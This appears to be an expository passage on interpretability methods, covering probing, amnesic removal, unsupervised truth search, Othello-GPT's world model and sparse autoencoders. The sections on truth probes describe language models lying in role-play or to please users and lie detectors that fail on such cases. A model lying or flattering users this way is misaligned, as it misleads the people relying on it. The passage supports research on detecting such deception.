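Even a selective probe shows only that information is present. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences, so knowing the tense could not help. Yet a probe could tell past from present in one network's activations with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for a network trained on mixed tenses. Much of the information came from the ready-made word vectors the networks started with. With random vectors instead, accuracy fell to 60–63%, still above the 50% expected from guessing.

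To find out whether a network uses a concept, researchers have to change the activations and see what happens to the output. The simplest test removes the probe's direction. If ŵ is the probe's direction scaled to length 1, the new activation is

a′ = a − (a · ŵ) ŵ

and the old probe can no longer read anything from it. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) applied this to a truth probe and changed the model's behaviour on 18.1% of statements, while removing a few randomly chosen components changed it on 0.7%. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) got the opposite result with networks that solve Sudoku and mazes. Probes could read many facts about the state of the puzzle, but removing their directions did about as little as removing random ones.

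*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows why these results don't establish that the language model uses truth or that the puzzle solvers ignore the facts about the puzzle. Suppose a network stores the same answer twice, as (y, y), and the probe reads the first copy. Removing that direction leaves (0, y), and a new probe can still read the answer. If later layers use the first copy, performance collapses although the information is still there. If they use the second copy, performance doesn't change although the network depends on the information. Jiang removed a direction in small networks that track brackets and count ones and zeros, then trained new probes, which recovered the original accuracy.

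A better test repeats the removal. Researchers train a probe, remove its direction, train another on what is left, and continue until no linear probe does better than guessing. They then compare the damage with the damage from removing the same number of random directions. In Jiang's experiments, representations that had looked unused turned out to account for most of the task performance. Removing them reduced the accuracy of two pretrained models by 71% and 89% in relative terms, compared with under 3% for random directions.

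*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) introduced the method and applied it to BERT, a language model from Google. Probes could detect both a word's broad part of speech (92% accuracy) and whether it begins a phrase (85%). Removing information about part of speech cut BERT's accuracy at predicting words from 94% to 62%, whereas removing the same number of random directions cut it only to 90%. Removing information about phrase beginnings did no harm. The difference was smaller when the researchers hid the word to be predicted, as in BERT's training. In that test, removing information about phrase boundaries lowered accuracy by about one percentage point.

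Repeated removal can also take out too much, since it deletes anything correlated with the label. Elazar and colleagues checked for this by giving the network the true labels and retraining its last stage. Accuracy recovered fully for part of speech, but for the grammatical links between words it reached only 74%, compared with 94% before the removal, so the procedure had probably removed something else too. In the rudeness example, a removal test would show that the network uses something the researchers removed, but not that it was rudeness.

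### Searching for truth without truth labels

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) works without labels. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) wanted to find out what a model knows even when it writes something false or when people don't know the answer. They reasoned that truth has a structure few other concepts share, because a statement and its negation can't both be true.

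They took yes-or-no questions such as "Are cats mammals?" and wrote each one out twice, once answered "Yes" and once answered "No". They recorded the activations for both versions. The most obvious difference between the two is the last word, so they subtracted the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" version and the average "No" activation from every "No" version. They then trained a linear probe to give each version a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No", by making the sum of two penalties as small as possible:

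consistency penalty = (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))²

confidence penalty = (the smaller of p⁺ and p⁻)²

Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 are consistent and fairly confident, with a total penalty of 0.01. Answering 0.5 to everything is also consistent, but has a penalty of 0.25.

Across five models and ten sets of questions, CCS was right 71.2% of the time on average, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. When Burns and colleagues placed wrongly answered questions before the real ones, the accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS stayed above 80%.

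CCS falls between the two approaches. The probe is trained without labels for which answers are true, so what the model represents as true can differ from what we consider true. But people choose the questions, write the pairs so that truth is what differs, and decide to subtract the effect of the "Yes" and "No" endings. The penalties also don't determine which end of the direction means "true". In their evaluation, Burns and colleagues chose the end that gave the higher accuracy, which requires knowing the answers, though they also described a way to choose without them.

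Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the penalties are not specific to truth. A probe can bring both penalties to zero by tracking any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters. The probe assigns 1 to the "Yes" version and 0 to the "No" version when the number is even, and the reverse when it is odd. The proof does not show that training would find such a probe, so they also ran experiments.

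In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. CCS no longer did better than chance at telling favourable reviews from unfavourable ones, and many of its probes sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word. In another, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and CCS recovered her opinion instead of the review's. They caution that the probe may only have detected whether Alice's word matched the word in the answer. In a subtler version, they wrote in the prompt that Alice always gives wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Nearly half the probes, which differed only in their random starting values, then gave her wrong answers about companies while getting other topics right.

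Schouten and Bloem later explained that CCS favours prominent features because its confidence penalty rewards directions along which the activations vary a lot, whatever those directions represent. CCS was 99% accurate on statements about cities, where the pairs isolated one contrast, but only 54% accurate on a set of harder inference questions, where the pairs did not. Better-designed pairs would help, but they require more human work on the categories. Farquhar and colleagues expect a deeper problem to remain, because representing what many different people believe helps a model predict internet text, and each set of beliefs is as consistent as the truth.

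### Do truth probes work on new kinds of lie?

If a probe has found truth, it should work on lies unlike those in its training examples. Success on new topics is weak evidence that it has. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on lies about geography perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history, but all the lies followed the same template, and the probe may have detected the template instead of the lying.

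*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) also varied the kind of truth. Probes trained on any one of five kinds, including definitions, logic and facts about fictional worlds, generally worked on the other four. But they scored about 0.55, barely better than guessing, on lies told to agree with a user who claims expertise, and did equally badly when the prompt asked the model to play a dishonest person. A single probe trained on all of these cases did well on each of them, so there was a general direction that the narrower training sets had missed. The model may not use that direction, however. Most of the narrow directions slightly raised a smaller model's preference for correct answers when added to its activations, but the general direction slightly lowered it.

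Some of these failures come from the labels. The same response can count as honest in one experiment and as a lie in another. When the model plays a dishonest person, Ying and colleagues count a true statement as the lie, because it goes against what the user asked for. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) counts a false statement as a lie even in role-play, because it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant.

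*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) points out that training examples often fail to separate truth from obedience. When a model is instructed to answer correctly and always does, "true" and "the answer it is supposed to give" produce identical labels, and adding more such examples can't separate them. When the instructions call for a lie, the two labels become opposites, and a probe that tracks the prescribed answer scores below chance. This could be why one of the detectors that Natarajan and colleagues tested did worse than guessing.

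Von Klinski and colleagues tested whether probes for truthfulness confuse it with following instructions. They asked a model for a sum and told it to put the answer in square brackets, then supplied either the correct answer in round brackets or a wrong one in square brackets. Eight of nine existing probes scored below 0.4, which means they tended to rate the wrong answer in square brackets as more truthful. The ninth did well on this test but worse than chance on others.

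The researchers also had models play characters such as a flat-earther. Most of the probes scored between 0.86 and 0.94 when false answers came from the character and true ones from the ordinary assistant, but in that test the prompt alone was enough to tell them apart. When both answers followed the flat-earther's prompt, one probe's score fell from 0.90 to 0.33.

Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a new probe, adding examples in which the instructions demand a wrong answer. It scored 0.976 on the shared prompts, so much of the earlier failure came from confusing truth with obedience or with how likely the model was to give an answer. But a probe can pass every test for such confusions and still fail. One of the older probes reads the activations when the model answers the follow-up question "Did you lie?". On Gemma 4, a newer model, it passed all three of the researchers' tests almost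 perfectly but scored 0.171 on the shared prompts, probably because of another confusion that nobody had thought to test for.

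## What happens when the network's categories differ from the researcher's?

When a lie detector fails on a language model, it is hard to say why, because nobody has an independent record of how the model sorts true statements from false ones. Board games are easier to study because a short program can work out the correct position after every move. The best-known case is a network called Othello-GPT. Researchers first searched it for the obvious categories and got a puzzling result, which made sense only after somebody guessed better categories.

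### A network that never saw the board

Two players, Black and White, play Othello on an eight-by-eight board. On each move, a player places a disc that must trap at least one enemy disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's colour. The trapped discs then change colour. A single move can flip discs on the far side of the board, so a list of moves doesn't directly show who holds which square.

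Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small GPT-type network to predict the next move in 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. The network received only the moves, each as an arbitrary symbol, with no rules or any sign that a board existed. After training, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before. Memorised games can't explain this, because the error rate rose only to 0.02% when the researchers left out every training game that began with one particular opening move, a quarter of all possible games.

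Next they trained probes to report whether each square was black, white or empty. At the best layer, linear probes were wrong 20.4% of the time, not much better than the 27% or so for linear probes on an untrained copy of the network. Probes with an extra, nonlinear layer were wrong only 1.7% of the time. On the untrained copy they were still wrong about 25% of the time, so the extra layer alone can't explain the low error rate.

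To test whether the network used this information, Li and colleagues adjusted its activations step by step until the nonlinear probe classified one square as holding a different disc. They then compared the network's predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. The predictions contained 0.12 errors on average, compared with 2.68 without the edits. The edits worked even for boards that no legal game can reach (0.06 errors compared with 2.59). Li and colleagues concluded that the network represented the board in a form that was nonlinear "in an essential way", which counted against the hope that concepts could be read off as directions.

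### One square over two moves

The network was storing something slightly different from colour. Suppose it has one direction for the square F5. An activation extends +1 along it when the disc there belongs to the player about to move, and −1 when it belongs to the opponent. A white disc sits on F5 for two moves and nobody flips it:

| Disc on F5 | Black to move | White to move |
|---|---|---|
| White | −1 (opponent's) | +1 (own) |
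| Black | +1 (own) | −1 (opponent's) |

The disc stays white, but the number changes from −1 to +1. A linear probe for "white" has to treat a higher number as evidence either for white or against it. In both cases, it will be right on one player's turns and wrong on the other's, so overall it does no better than chance.

Giving a linear probe whose turn it is as an extra input doesn't help it recover a disc's colour. If the first number is +1 when the disc belongs to the player to move and −1 when it belongs to the opponent, the second is +1 when White is to move and −1 when Black is. White discs then lie at (+1, +1) and (−1, −1), and black discs at (+1, −1) and (−1, +1). Each pair occupies opposite corners of a square, so no straight line separates the white discs from the black ones. Multiplying the two numbers does separate them, because the product is +1 for every white disc and −1 for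 every black one. A nonlinear probe can learn to do something equivalent, but then the probe is computing the colour itself from two simpler facts that the network stores as directions.

This also explains the linear probes' middling scores. About 53% of the squares in the data are empty, and a linear probe can easily identify them, since a square is empty until somebody plays there. A probe that labelled every empty square correctly and picked colours at random for the rest would be right about 76% of the time, close to the 75–80% that linear probes for colour achieved in the two main studies.

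### How the better categories were guessed

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, suspected that a simpler, linear representation lay behind the nonlinear result, because a network consists largely of matrix multiplications, which can easily use information stored along directions. Nanda recounts in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* that Chris Olah had predicted the probe was computing the colours from an underlying linear representation, while Martin Wattenberg, one of Li's co-authors, thought the representation really was nonlinear.

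Nanda first looked at individual neurons and noticed that some were active on every other move. One of them, neuron 1393 in layer 5, seemed to respond on odd-numbered moves when D1 was white and E2 was black, and on even-numbered moves when the colors were reversed. Black plays the odd-numbered moves, so in both cases the opponent held D1 and the player to move held E2.

He then trained linear probes for colour on only the odd moves or only the even moves, and they were almost perfect. A probe trained on one set also worked reasonably well on the other if he reversed its answers.

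Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, tested the idea systematically on Li's network. At their best layers, linear probes for "black", "white" and "empty" were 75.0% accurate and nonlinear probes 98.7%. Linear probes on the same network reached 99.6% when the labels were changed to "mine", "yours" and "empty".

Editing the board also became simpler. Instead of making many small adjustments, the researchers added the "mine" or "yours" direction for a square to the activations. This left an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without an edit. Adding the "empty" direction to erase a disc left an average of 0.02 errors. They also found parts of the network that gather information only from the current player's earlier moves, and others that gather it only from the opponent's, as expected if the network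 builds the board in terms of "mine" and "yours".

### Were black and white the wrong categories?

Anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate between the original colour categories and ownership without losing information. This is why the first interventions worked. At any given move, changing a disc from white to black also changes its owner, so an edit aimed at colour has the same effect as one aimed at ownership. A successful intervention therefore did not show that the researchers had found the network's own categories.

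The argument for "mine" and "yours" is that they simplify the description. One rule then describes neuron 1393 instead of two, and researchers can edit the representation by addition. The categories also suit the task, because reversing every colour on the board and swapping the players leaves the legal moves unchanged. But simplicity depends partly on the observer. Nanda and colleagues imagine a network that calculates gravity, with a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. One researcher could call this a nonlinear representation of distance, and another could call it a linear representation of squared distance, which is the quantity in Newton's law.

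If Li and colleagues had tried only linear probes, they could reasonably have concluded that the network had no representation of the board. They found one with nonlinear probes but misjudged its form. An outside-in search can miss a representation or mistake its form, so a low probe score is weak evidence that a concept is absent.

However, outside-in researchers corrected the mistake within about a year by training probes for new categories. The clue came from a neuron that Nanda had not selected for any category, as in an inside-out search. He could make sense of it only because he already thought in terms of squares and discs.

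### Later findings about the board

*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) separately found a linear representation of the board that affects the network's moves. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello and concluded that they all learned the board's layout.

The board is only part of the explanation, though. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of a game, the network often computes the legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where a probe can read the complete board. Late in the game most squares are full and most empty ones are legal, so a shortcut may be enough. The training games also matter. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) describes earlier work on a version trained on championship games, which could predict a move after one opening but reject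 it after another that led to the same position.

"Mine" and "yours" may not be the final categories either. Probes for the full board use 192 directions, one for each of three states on each of 64 squares. Treated as a list, they give no hint that "F5 is mine" and "F5 is empty" concern the same square. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, trained a probe that learns one vector r for each square, one vector f for each state, and a rule that turns an activation into a table B linking the two:

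score for a square and a state = rᵀ B f

This probe also reached 99% accuracy, using 57.5% as many adjustable numbers as the 192 separate directions. The researchers could recover the original directions from it almost exactly, so those directions may be partial views of a more organised structure.

However, people chose this structure too. Another version, which describes each square by its row and column, was also nearly perfect, so accuracy alone can't show whether the network works with squares or with rows and columns.

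### How much of the board do dictionaries find?

Dictionary learning describes each activation as a sum of a few vectors learned without labels. In *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability*, He, Ge and colleagues (2024) applied this method to a smaller Othello network and found features for "own piece on e-2", "opponent's piece on f-1", "c-3 is empty" and "b-3 is a legal move". Some features combined a move with its effect, such as playing on a-4 and flipping the piece above. The researchers reported finding every type of feature that earlier probes had found, but did not measure how many of each.

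In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) trained more than 500 sparse autoencoders on Li's Othello network and as many on a similar chess network. They then compared the autoencoders' features with a list of facts about the board, such as "there is a knight on F3", using two scores that each run from 0 to 1.

Coverage finds the single feature that best matches each fact on the list and averages the quality of those matches. Reconstruction identifies features that are active almost only when some fact is true, then uses all of them together to fill in the board.

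Suppose one's own disc is on C3 in 100 positions, and a feature is active in 40 of them and nowhere else. The feature never gives a false alarm, but it misses 60 cases. The usual measure of a match, F1, combines these two rates:

F1 = 2 × 1.0 × 0.4 / (1.0 + 0.4) ≈ 0.57

That is a poor match for coverage. But if other features reliably pick out the remaining 60 positions, the group reconstructs the square perfectly. The best results were:

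| Method | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary, untrained network | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Dictionary, trained network | 0.52 | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| Linear probes | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The dictionaries captured most of the board, but a single feature usually didn't represent one fact about one square. *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* (2025) presents this as an advantage, and concludes that dictionaries better show how features combine, while linear probes mainly find what is useful for classification.

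These tests all compare features with categories that people already had. Features that match nothing on the list don't affect coverage, whether they are noise or concepts nobody has thought of. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their scores are "sensitive to researcher preconceptions". They noticed that features usually track whether a piece belongs to the player to move, rather than its colour. To avoid complications, they used only activations from just before White's turn, when "white" and "mine" mean the same thing, so their scores can't show which labelling suits the dictionary better.

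Both studies also came after Nanda's relabelling. An algorithm without labels produced features for own and opponent's pieces, which is encouraging, but the people interpreting those features knew to look for them. Someone expecting black and white might have seen a feature that responded to black pieces on some moves and white pieces on others, and set it aside as uninterpretable.

In *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Zhang (2026) used a series of yes-or-no questions about the game to predict when each sparse autoencoder feature would be active in a network for a 6×6 board. The questions predicted 35.8% of features almost perfectly in the first layer and 6.8% in the last. Zhang attributed much of the shortfall to the list of questions, estimating that it couldn't adequately describe 13–20% of features. Some of these may be meaningful patterns that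 players have never named, but a poor match doesn't establish that.

### Addition by rotation

In Othello, the better categories could still be described in ordinary words. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied small networks that did modular addition, the clock arithmetic mentioned earlier. These networks used categories further from what most people would try. They turned each number into a position on a circle and added two numbers by combining their rotations.

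On a 12-hour clock each hour is a turn of 30°, so 9 becomes 270° and 5 becomes 150°. The network represents an angle by its cosine and sine, which are waves that repeat as the number grows. For 9 these are 0 and −1, and for 5 they are about −0.87 and 0.5. Two identities from school trigonometry give the combined angle:

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B = 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B = (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87

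A cosine of 0.5 and a sine of 0.87 correspond to 60°, which is 2 o'clock, the right answer. A researcher who looked for a step that subtracts 12 when the sum passes 12 wouldn't find one. This method doesn't need that step, because a full turn doesn't change a position on a circle.

To pick an answer, the network can then score each candidate c by the cosine of the gap between 60° and 30° × c. The correct answer scores 1, but 1 and 3 o'clock come close, at 0.87. A second wave that turns five times as fast separates them. Each hour is 150° on this wave, so the neighbours score −0.87 and their totals across both waves are zero. The correct answer totals 2, and no other candidate totals more than 1. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) explains that the real networks used between three and eight such frequencies. *A Toy Model of Universality*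 (2023) gives the size of the clock as 113.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues found the method by examining the weights and activations, and confirmed it by removing particular waves to see the effect. This was closer to an inside-out search, since nobody had told the networks to use circles. But the researchers recognised the pattern because mathematicians had long ago worked out how to break a signal into waves. A later paper, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, describes earlier findings that different training settings produce different mechanisms for the same task, and that one simple type of network uses far more frequencies than another.

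An algorithm without labels could miss the circle as well. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found that sparse autoencoders trained on language models tend to break a curved concept into many overlapping features, each covering part of it. For the clock, one might learn a feature for "around 3" and another for "around 4". Both features could be accurate and easy to label, and researchers could still fail to notice that the network adds by rotating around a circle.

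## How does dictionary learning find concepts without labels?

A sparse autoencoder learns a set of vectors by reconstructing each recorded activation from only a few of them. Its training uses no labels for concepts such as numbers or clocks, so a feature for "around 3" has to come from the activations. Researchers turned to this method after two simpler ways of dividing up activations gave disappointing results.

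### Why not neurons or principal components?

The simplest choice is to treat each neuron, which supplies one entry of the activation, as a concept. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in an image network that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. A neuron in the small language model trained for the paper responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

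In some parts of a network, there is no reason to expect a single entry of a vector to mean anything. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes a thought experiment in which a random linear transformation is applied to a model's word vectors and the reverse transformation is built into the next layer. Every entry in the word vectors would change, but the model would behave exactly as before.

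Principal component analysis (PCA) looks for directions instead. It finds the direction along which the activations vary most, then the perpendicular direction that captures the most remaining variation, and so on. But PCA can't find more directions than the activation has entries, which Sharkey and colleagues give as a main reason researchers moved on. It also forces the directions to be perpendicular, though the network's own may not be. And it ranks them by variation, so a concept that matters only in rare contexts can easily end up mixed with other concepts.

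### More features than dimensions

The limit on the number of directions matters if networks use superposition, representing more concepts than an activation has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to compress five numbers into two and recover all five. When the five numbers were usually non-zero, the networks kept the two most important and dropped the rest, much as PCA would. When most of the numbers were usually zero, the networks stored more than two of them along overlapping directions.

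A two-dimensional example shows why rarity helps. Suppose five concepts have arrows spaced evenly around a circle, 72° apart. If only one concept is present, at strength 1, the activation also extends 0.31 along each neighbouring arrow. The network can remove this interference by ignoring any reading up to 0.31.

Errors arise when two concepts that are not neighbours occur together. Their arrows add up to a shorter arrow that points exactly at the absent concept between them. The absent concept reads 0.62 and the two present concepts read 0.19 each, so the filter lets through only the absent one. If each concept occurs independently in one input in a thousand, a given pair occurs together in one input in a million, and the extra capacity is worth the occasional error. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for vast numbers of nearly perpendicular directions, which interfere much less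 than these five.

Superposition is established in Elhage's tiny networks, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* still calls it a hypothesis about large language models. Polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition, because Bricken and colleagues also found them in models trained so that only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules superposition out.

They explain this with a single on-off neuron and four unrelated, equally common situations, A to D, each followed by a different word. If the neuron responds only to A, the model knows the next word in A but has to guess among three words in the other situations, for an average loss of ¾ × ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If the neuron responds to both A and B, the model always guesses between two words, and the loss falls to ln 2 ≈ 0.69, so it predicts better when the neuron mixes two unrelated situations.

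### Inside a sparse autoencoder

An autoencoder is a network trained to reproduce its own input. A sparse autoencoder does so by way of a list of numbers, usually much longer than the activation, in which nearly every entry is zero. An encoder produces the list and a decoder turns it back into an activation:

z = ReLU(W_enc (a − b) + c)

â = W_dec z + b

Here a is the activation, â is the reconstruction, and z has one entry for each dictionary feature. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so each feature is either off or has a positive value. Each row of W_enc works like a probe for a category that nobody chose. The matching column of W_dec is the vector that the feature adds to the reconstruction, and these columns form the dictionary. The terms b and c are constant offsets.

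Training makes the following loss as small as possible, on average over all the activations:

loss = ‖a − â‖² + λ (z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + …)

The first part is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is the sparsity penalty, and λ sets its weight. Researchers usually fix the length of every dictionary vector at 1. Otherwise, training could halve every entry of z and double every vector, which would halve the penalty without switching off any features.

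The penalty sums the sizes of the entries instead of counting the active ones, because a small change to an entry usually leaves the count the same, so training would have no gradient to use. But the penalty also shrinks entries that should be large. If one feature points in the same direction as an activation of length 1, the loss is (1 − z)² + λz, where z is the feature's entry. This is lowest at z = 1 − λ/2, so with λ = 0.2 the entry is 0.9 instead of 1.

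The TopK variant avoids this by keeping the k largest entries of z, setting the rest to zero, and training on the reconstruction error alone. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) used it to learn 16 million features from the activations of OpenAI's GPT-4. When they replaced the real activations with the reconstructions, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of its computing power.

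Older dictionary-learning algorithms search for a good combination of vectors separately for each activation. Bricken and colleagues tried several and chose the autoencoder partly because it can handle billions of activations. They also worried that a thorough search might recover information that the network itself cannot access. An encoder with one simple step is about as powerful as a layer of the network, so it is less likely to recover such information.

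Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) found in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* that short descriptions predicted the activity of dictionary features better than that of neurons or principal components. This advantage shrank in later layers and almost vanished in the last one.

In another of their tests, which didn't depend on descriptions, a model had to complete a sentence in which Alice gives Bob a snack. The researchers changed selected features to the values they take when the sentence names Vanessa instead of Bob. They needed to change fewer dictionary features than principal components to shift the model's predictions by the same amount. A dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty had no such advantage, so sparsity was partly responsible for it.

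### What "unsupervised" means here

Dictionary learning is unsupervised. The autoencoder is trained to reconstruct the network's activations, so nobody has to label examples. The resulting features can still match familiar concepts. Gao and colleagues tested how well the best single feature did on each of 61 classification tasks, such as recognising sentiment or the language of a text. On GPT-4, the scores improved throughout the autoencoder's training, even though that training didn't use the labels.

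Training sets the two matrices and the constants, but people choose nearly everything else, including the layer, the text, the number of features, λ or k, and the form of the equations. For example, Bricken and colleagues recorded 8 billion activations from a layer of 512 neurons, trained dictionaries with between 512 and 131,072 features, and chose to study one with 4,096 most closely.

These settings can determine what a dictionary finds. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov et al., 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes a test on artificial data built from 128 known features. TopK recovered 98.4% of them with k = 20 but only 23.4% with k = 50. For a real language model, nobody knows which k is right or whether a single right value exists.

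Human judgement also guides the tuning. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single score to measure whether an autoencoder was working and found none that satisfied them. They settled on a very large training set partly because more data made the features "subjectively" sharper. The loss rewards accurate, sparse reconstruction, but Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that this is not the same as recovering the structure the network uses. Squires and Ravikumar (2026) note in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* that training the same autoencoder again from a different random start can produce very different concepts.

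### Three activations and a diagonal

The loss can favour a concept that the network doesn't store separately. For example, suppose a network has one direction for "German" and a perpendicular one for "legal". A German recipe has the activation (1, 0), an English contract has (0, 1), and a German contract has (1, 1), which is the sum of the two directions.

A dictionary with one unit vector along each axis reconstructs all three perfectly. The German contract needs both features at strength 1, so it costs 2 under the sparsity penalty (leaving out λ). Now add a third unit vector along the diagonal, (0.71, 0.71). The German contract needs only this vector, at strength √2 ≈ 1.41:

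| Activation | Cost with two features | Cost with three features |
|---|---|---|
| German recipe (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| English contract (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| German contract (1, 1) | 2 | 1.41 |
| Total | 4 | 3.41 |

The reconstruction is equally good, the penalty is lower, and one feature is active where there used to be two. An ordinary encoder can produce this result. For an activation (x, y), it only has to compute:

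"German" = ReLU(x − y)

"legal" = ReLU(y − x)

"German legal text" = ReLU(1.41 (x + y − 1))

The "German" feature is now off for German contracts. Anyone using it to detect German would miss them, even though the network's own German direction is as active as before.

The same thing happens at other angles and strengths. If an activation uses two unit vectors at strengths p and q, with an angle θ between them, the penalty is p + q. A single unit vector in the activation's direction has a penalty of √(p² + q² + 2pq cos θ), which is always less unless the two vectors point the same way. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) considers a dictionary with an unlimited number of features. It can reach the lowest possible loss by giving every activation its own feature, but it would then only list the data without explaining it.

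Real dictionaries have a limited number of features, and ten yes-or-no properties already allow 1,023 combinations. A feature for "German legal text" lowers the sparsity penalty by 0.59λ each time a German contract appears. The same feature could instead represent a concept the dictionary lacks, which would reduce the reconstruction error. Common combinations are therefore the most likely to get their own features.

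TopK changes the incentive but doesn't remove it. With k = 1, the two axis vectors leave a squared error of 1 on the German contract, and the diagonal eliminates that error. With k = 2, both dictionaries reconstruct the inputs perfectly and have the same loss.

In this example, the compound "German legal text" came from neither a human list of concepts nor the network, which stores only the two parts. Another network might treat German contracts as a distinct kind of text, and the three activations could look exactly the same. To tell the two networks apart, researchers would have to look at what later layers do with the activation.

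### From photographs to language models

Dictionary learning, like the inside-out idea, has roots in neuroscience. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field applied it to small patches of natural photographs. Although they gave the algorithm no information about edges, many of the vectors it learned looked like short edges at particular positions and angles. Many cells in the primary visual cortex respond to the same patterns.

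In 2021, Yun et al. applied a similar method to the language model BERT. In 2023, Cunningham et al. and Bricken et al. published their autoencoder studies within weeks of each other. Both studies used small models, and the model in Bricken et al. had a single layer.

In 2024 Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic extended dictionary learning to a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet. Their largest dictionary had 34 million features, but only 12 million were active on any of the 10 million text fragments they checked. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of features could "die", or stop activating. They reduced the share to 7% in their GPT-4 dictionary, partly by adding a loss term that trained dead features to reconstruct what the others had missed.

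### Dictionary methods in 2026

The basic design has changed little. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses almost the same encoder and decoder as the 2023 studies. The sparsity rule has changed more, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that researchers now use the original penalty mainly as a baseline.

TopK remains common. BatchTopK fixes the average number of active features across a batch of activations, so a complicated input can use more features than a simple one. In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), some inputs used a single feature and others more than 80. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each feature and ignores any value below it. Google DeepMind uses JumpReLU in Gemma Scope 2, a public collection of dictionaries for its Gemma 3 models. Gated autoencoders decide whether a feature is active separately from how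 active it is, which avoids the shrinkage.

No rule works best in every case. BatchTopK did better than JumpReLU on GPT-2 Small, an older OpenAI model. On Gemma 2 2B, it reconstructed activations more accurately than JumpReLU at every setting, but disturbed the model's predictions less only at the sparsest setting.

Other researchers have changed the encoder. A standard encoder chooses all its features in one step, which works best when the dictionary vectors are nearly perpendicular. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) use an encoder that chooses one feature at a time, subtracts its contribution, and then chooses the feature that best matches what is left. On images of handwritten digits, it first chose something like a whole digit, then added individual pen strokes.

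Two related tools work with more than one set of activations. A transcoder predicts the output of one part of a network from its input, so its features describe a step of the computation. A crosscoder uses one shared set of features to reconstruct activations from several layers or from different models.

Cross-layer transcoders let a feature found at one layer contribute to the outputs of all the later ones. Researchers replace part of the network with these transcoders and trace how the features affect one another. In a test on an 18-layer model, the version that relied entirely on the transcoders' reconstructions for that part made the same top prediction as the original on only about half of the prompts.

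## How much of a dictionary comes from the network, and how much from the method?

The German contract's activations fitted two descriptions equally well, one with separate "German" and "legal" features and one with a single compound feature. Statisticians call this a problem of identifiability. Data identify an explanation only if every rival explanation predicts different data. When two explanations predict the same data in dictionary learning, the method determines which one is chosen.

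### Why unlabelled data are not enough

Squires and Ravikumar give a small example. Suppose an activation takes only two values, u and v, each half the time. One explanation has two equally common concepts, A, which always produces u, and B, which always produces v. Another has concept C, which is present three-quarters of the time and produces u two-thirds of the time and v otherwise, and concept D, which is present the rest of the time and always produces v. Both explanations predict u half the time (¾ × ⅔ = ½ for the second), so collecting more activations can't settle which is right. But a researcher who sees v would conclude that B is present under the first explanation, and that C or D is present, with equal odds, under the second.

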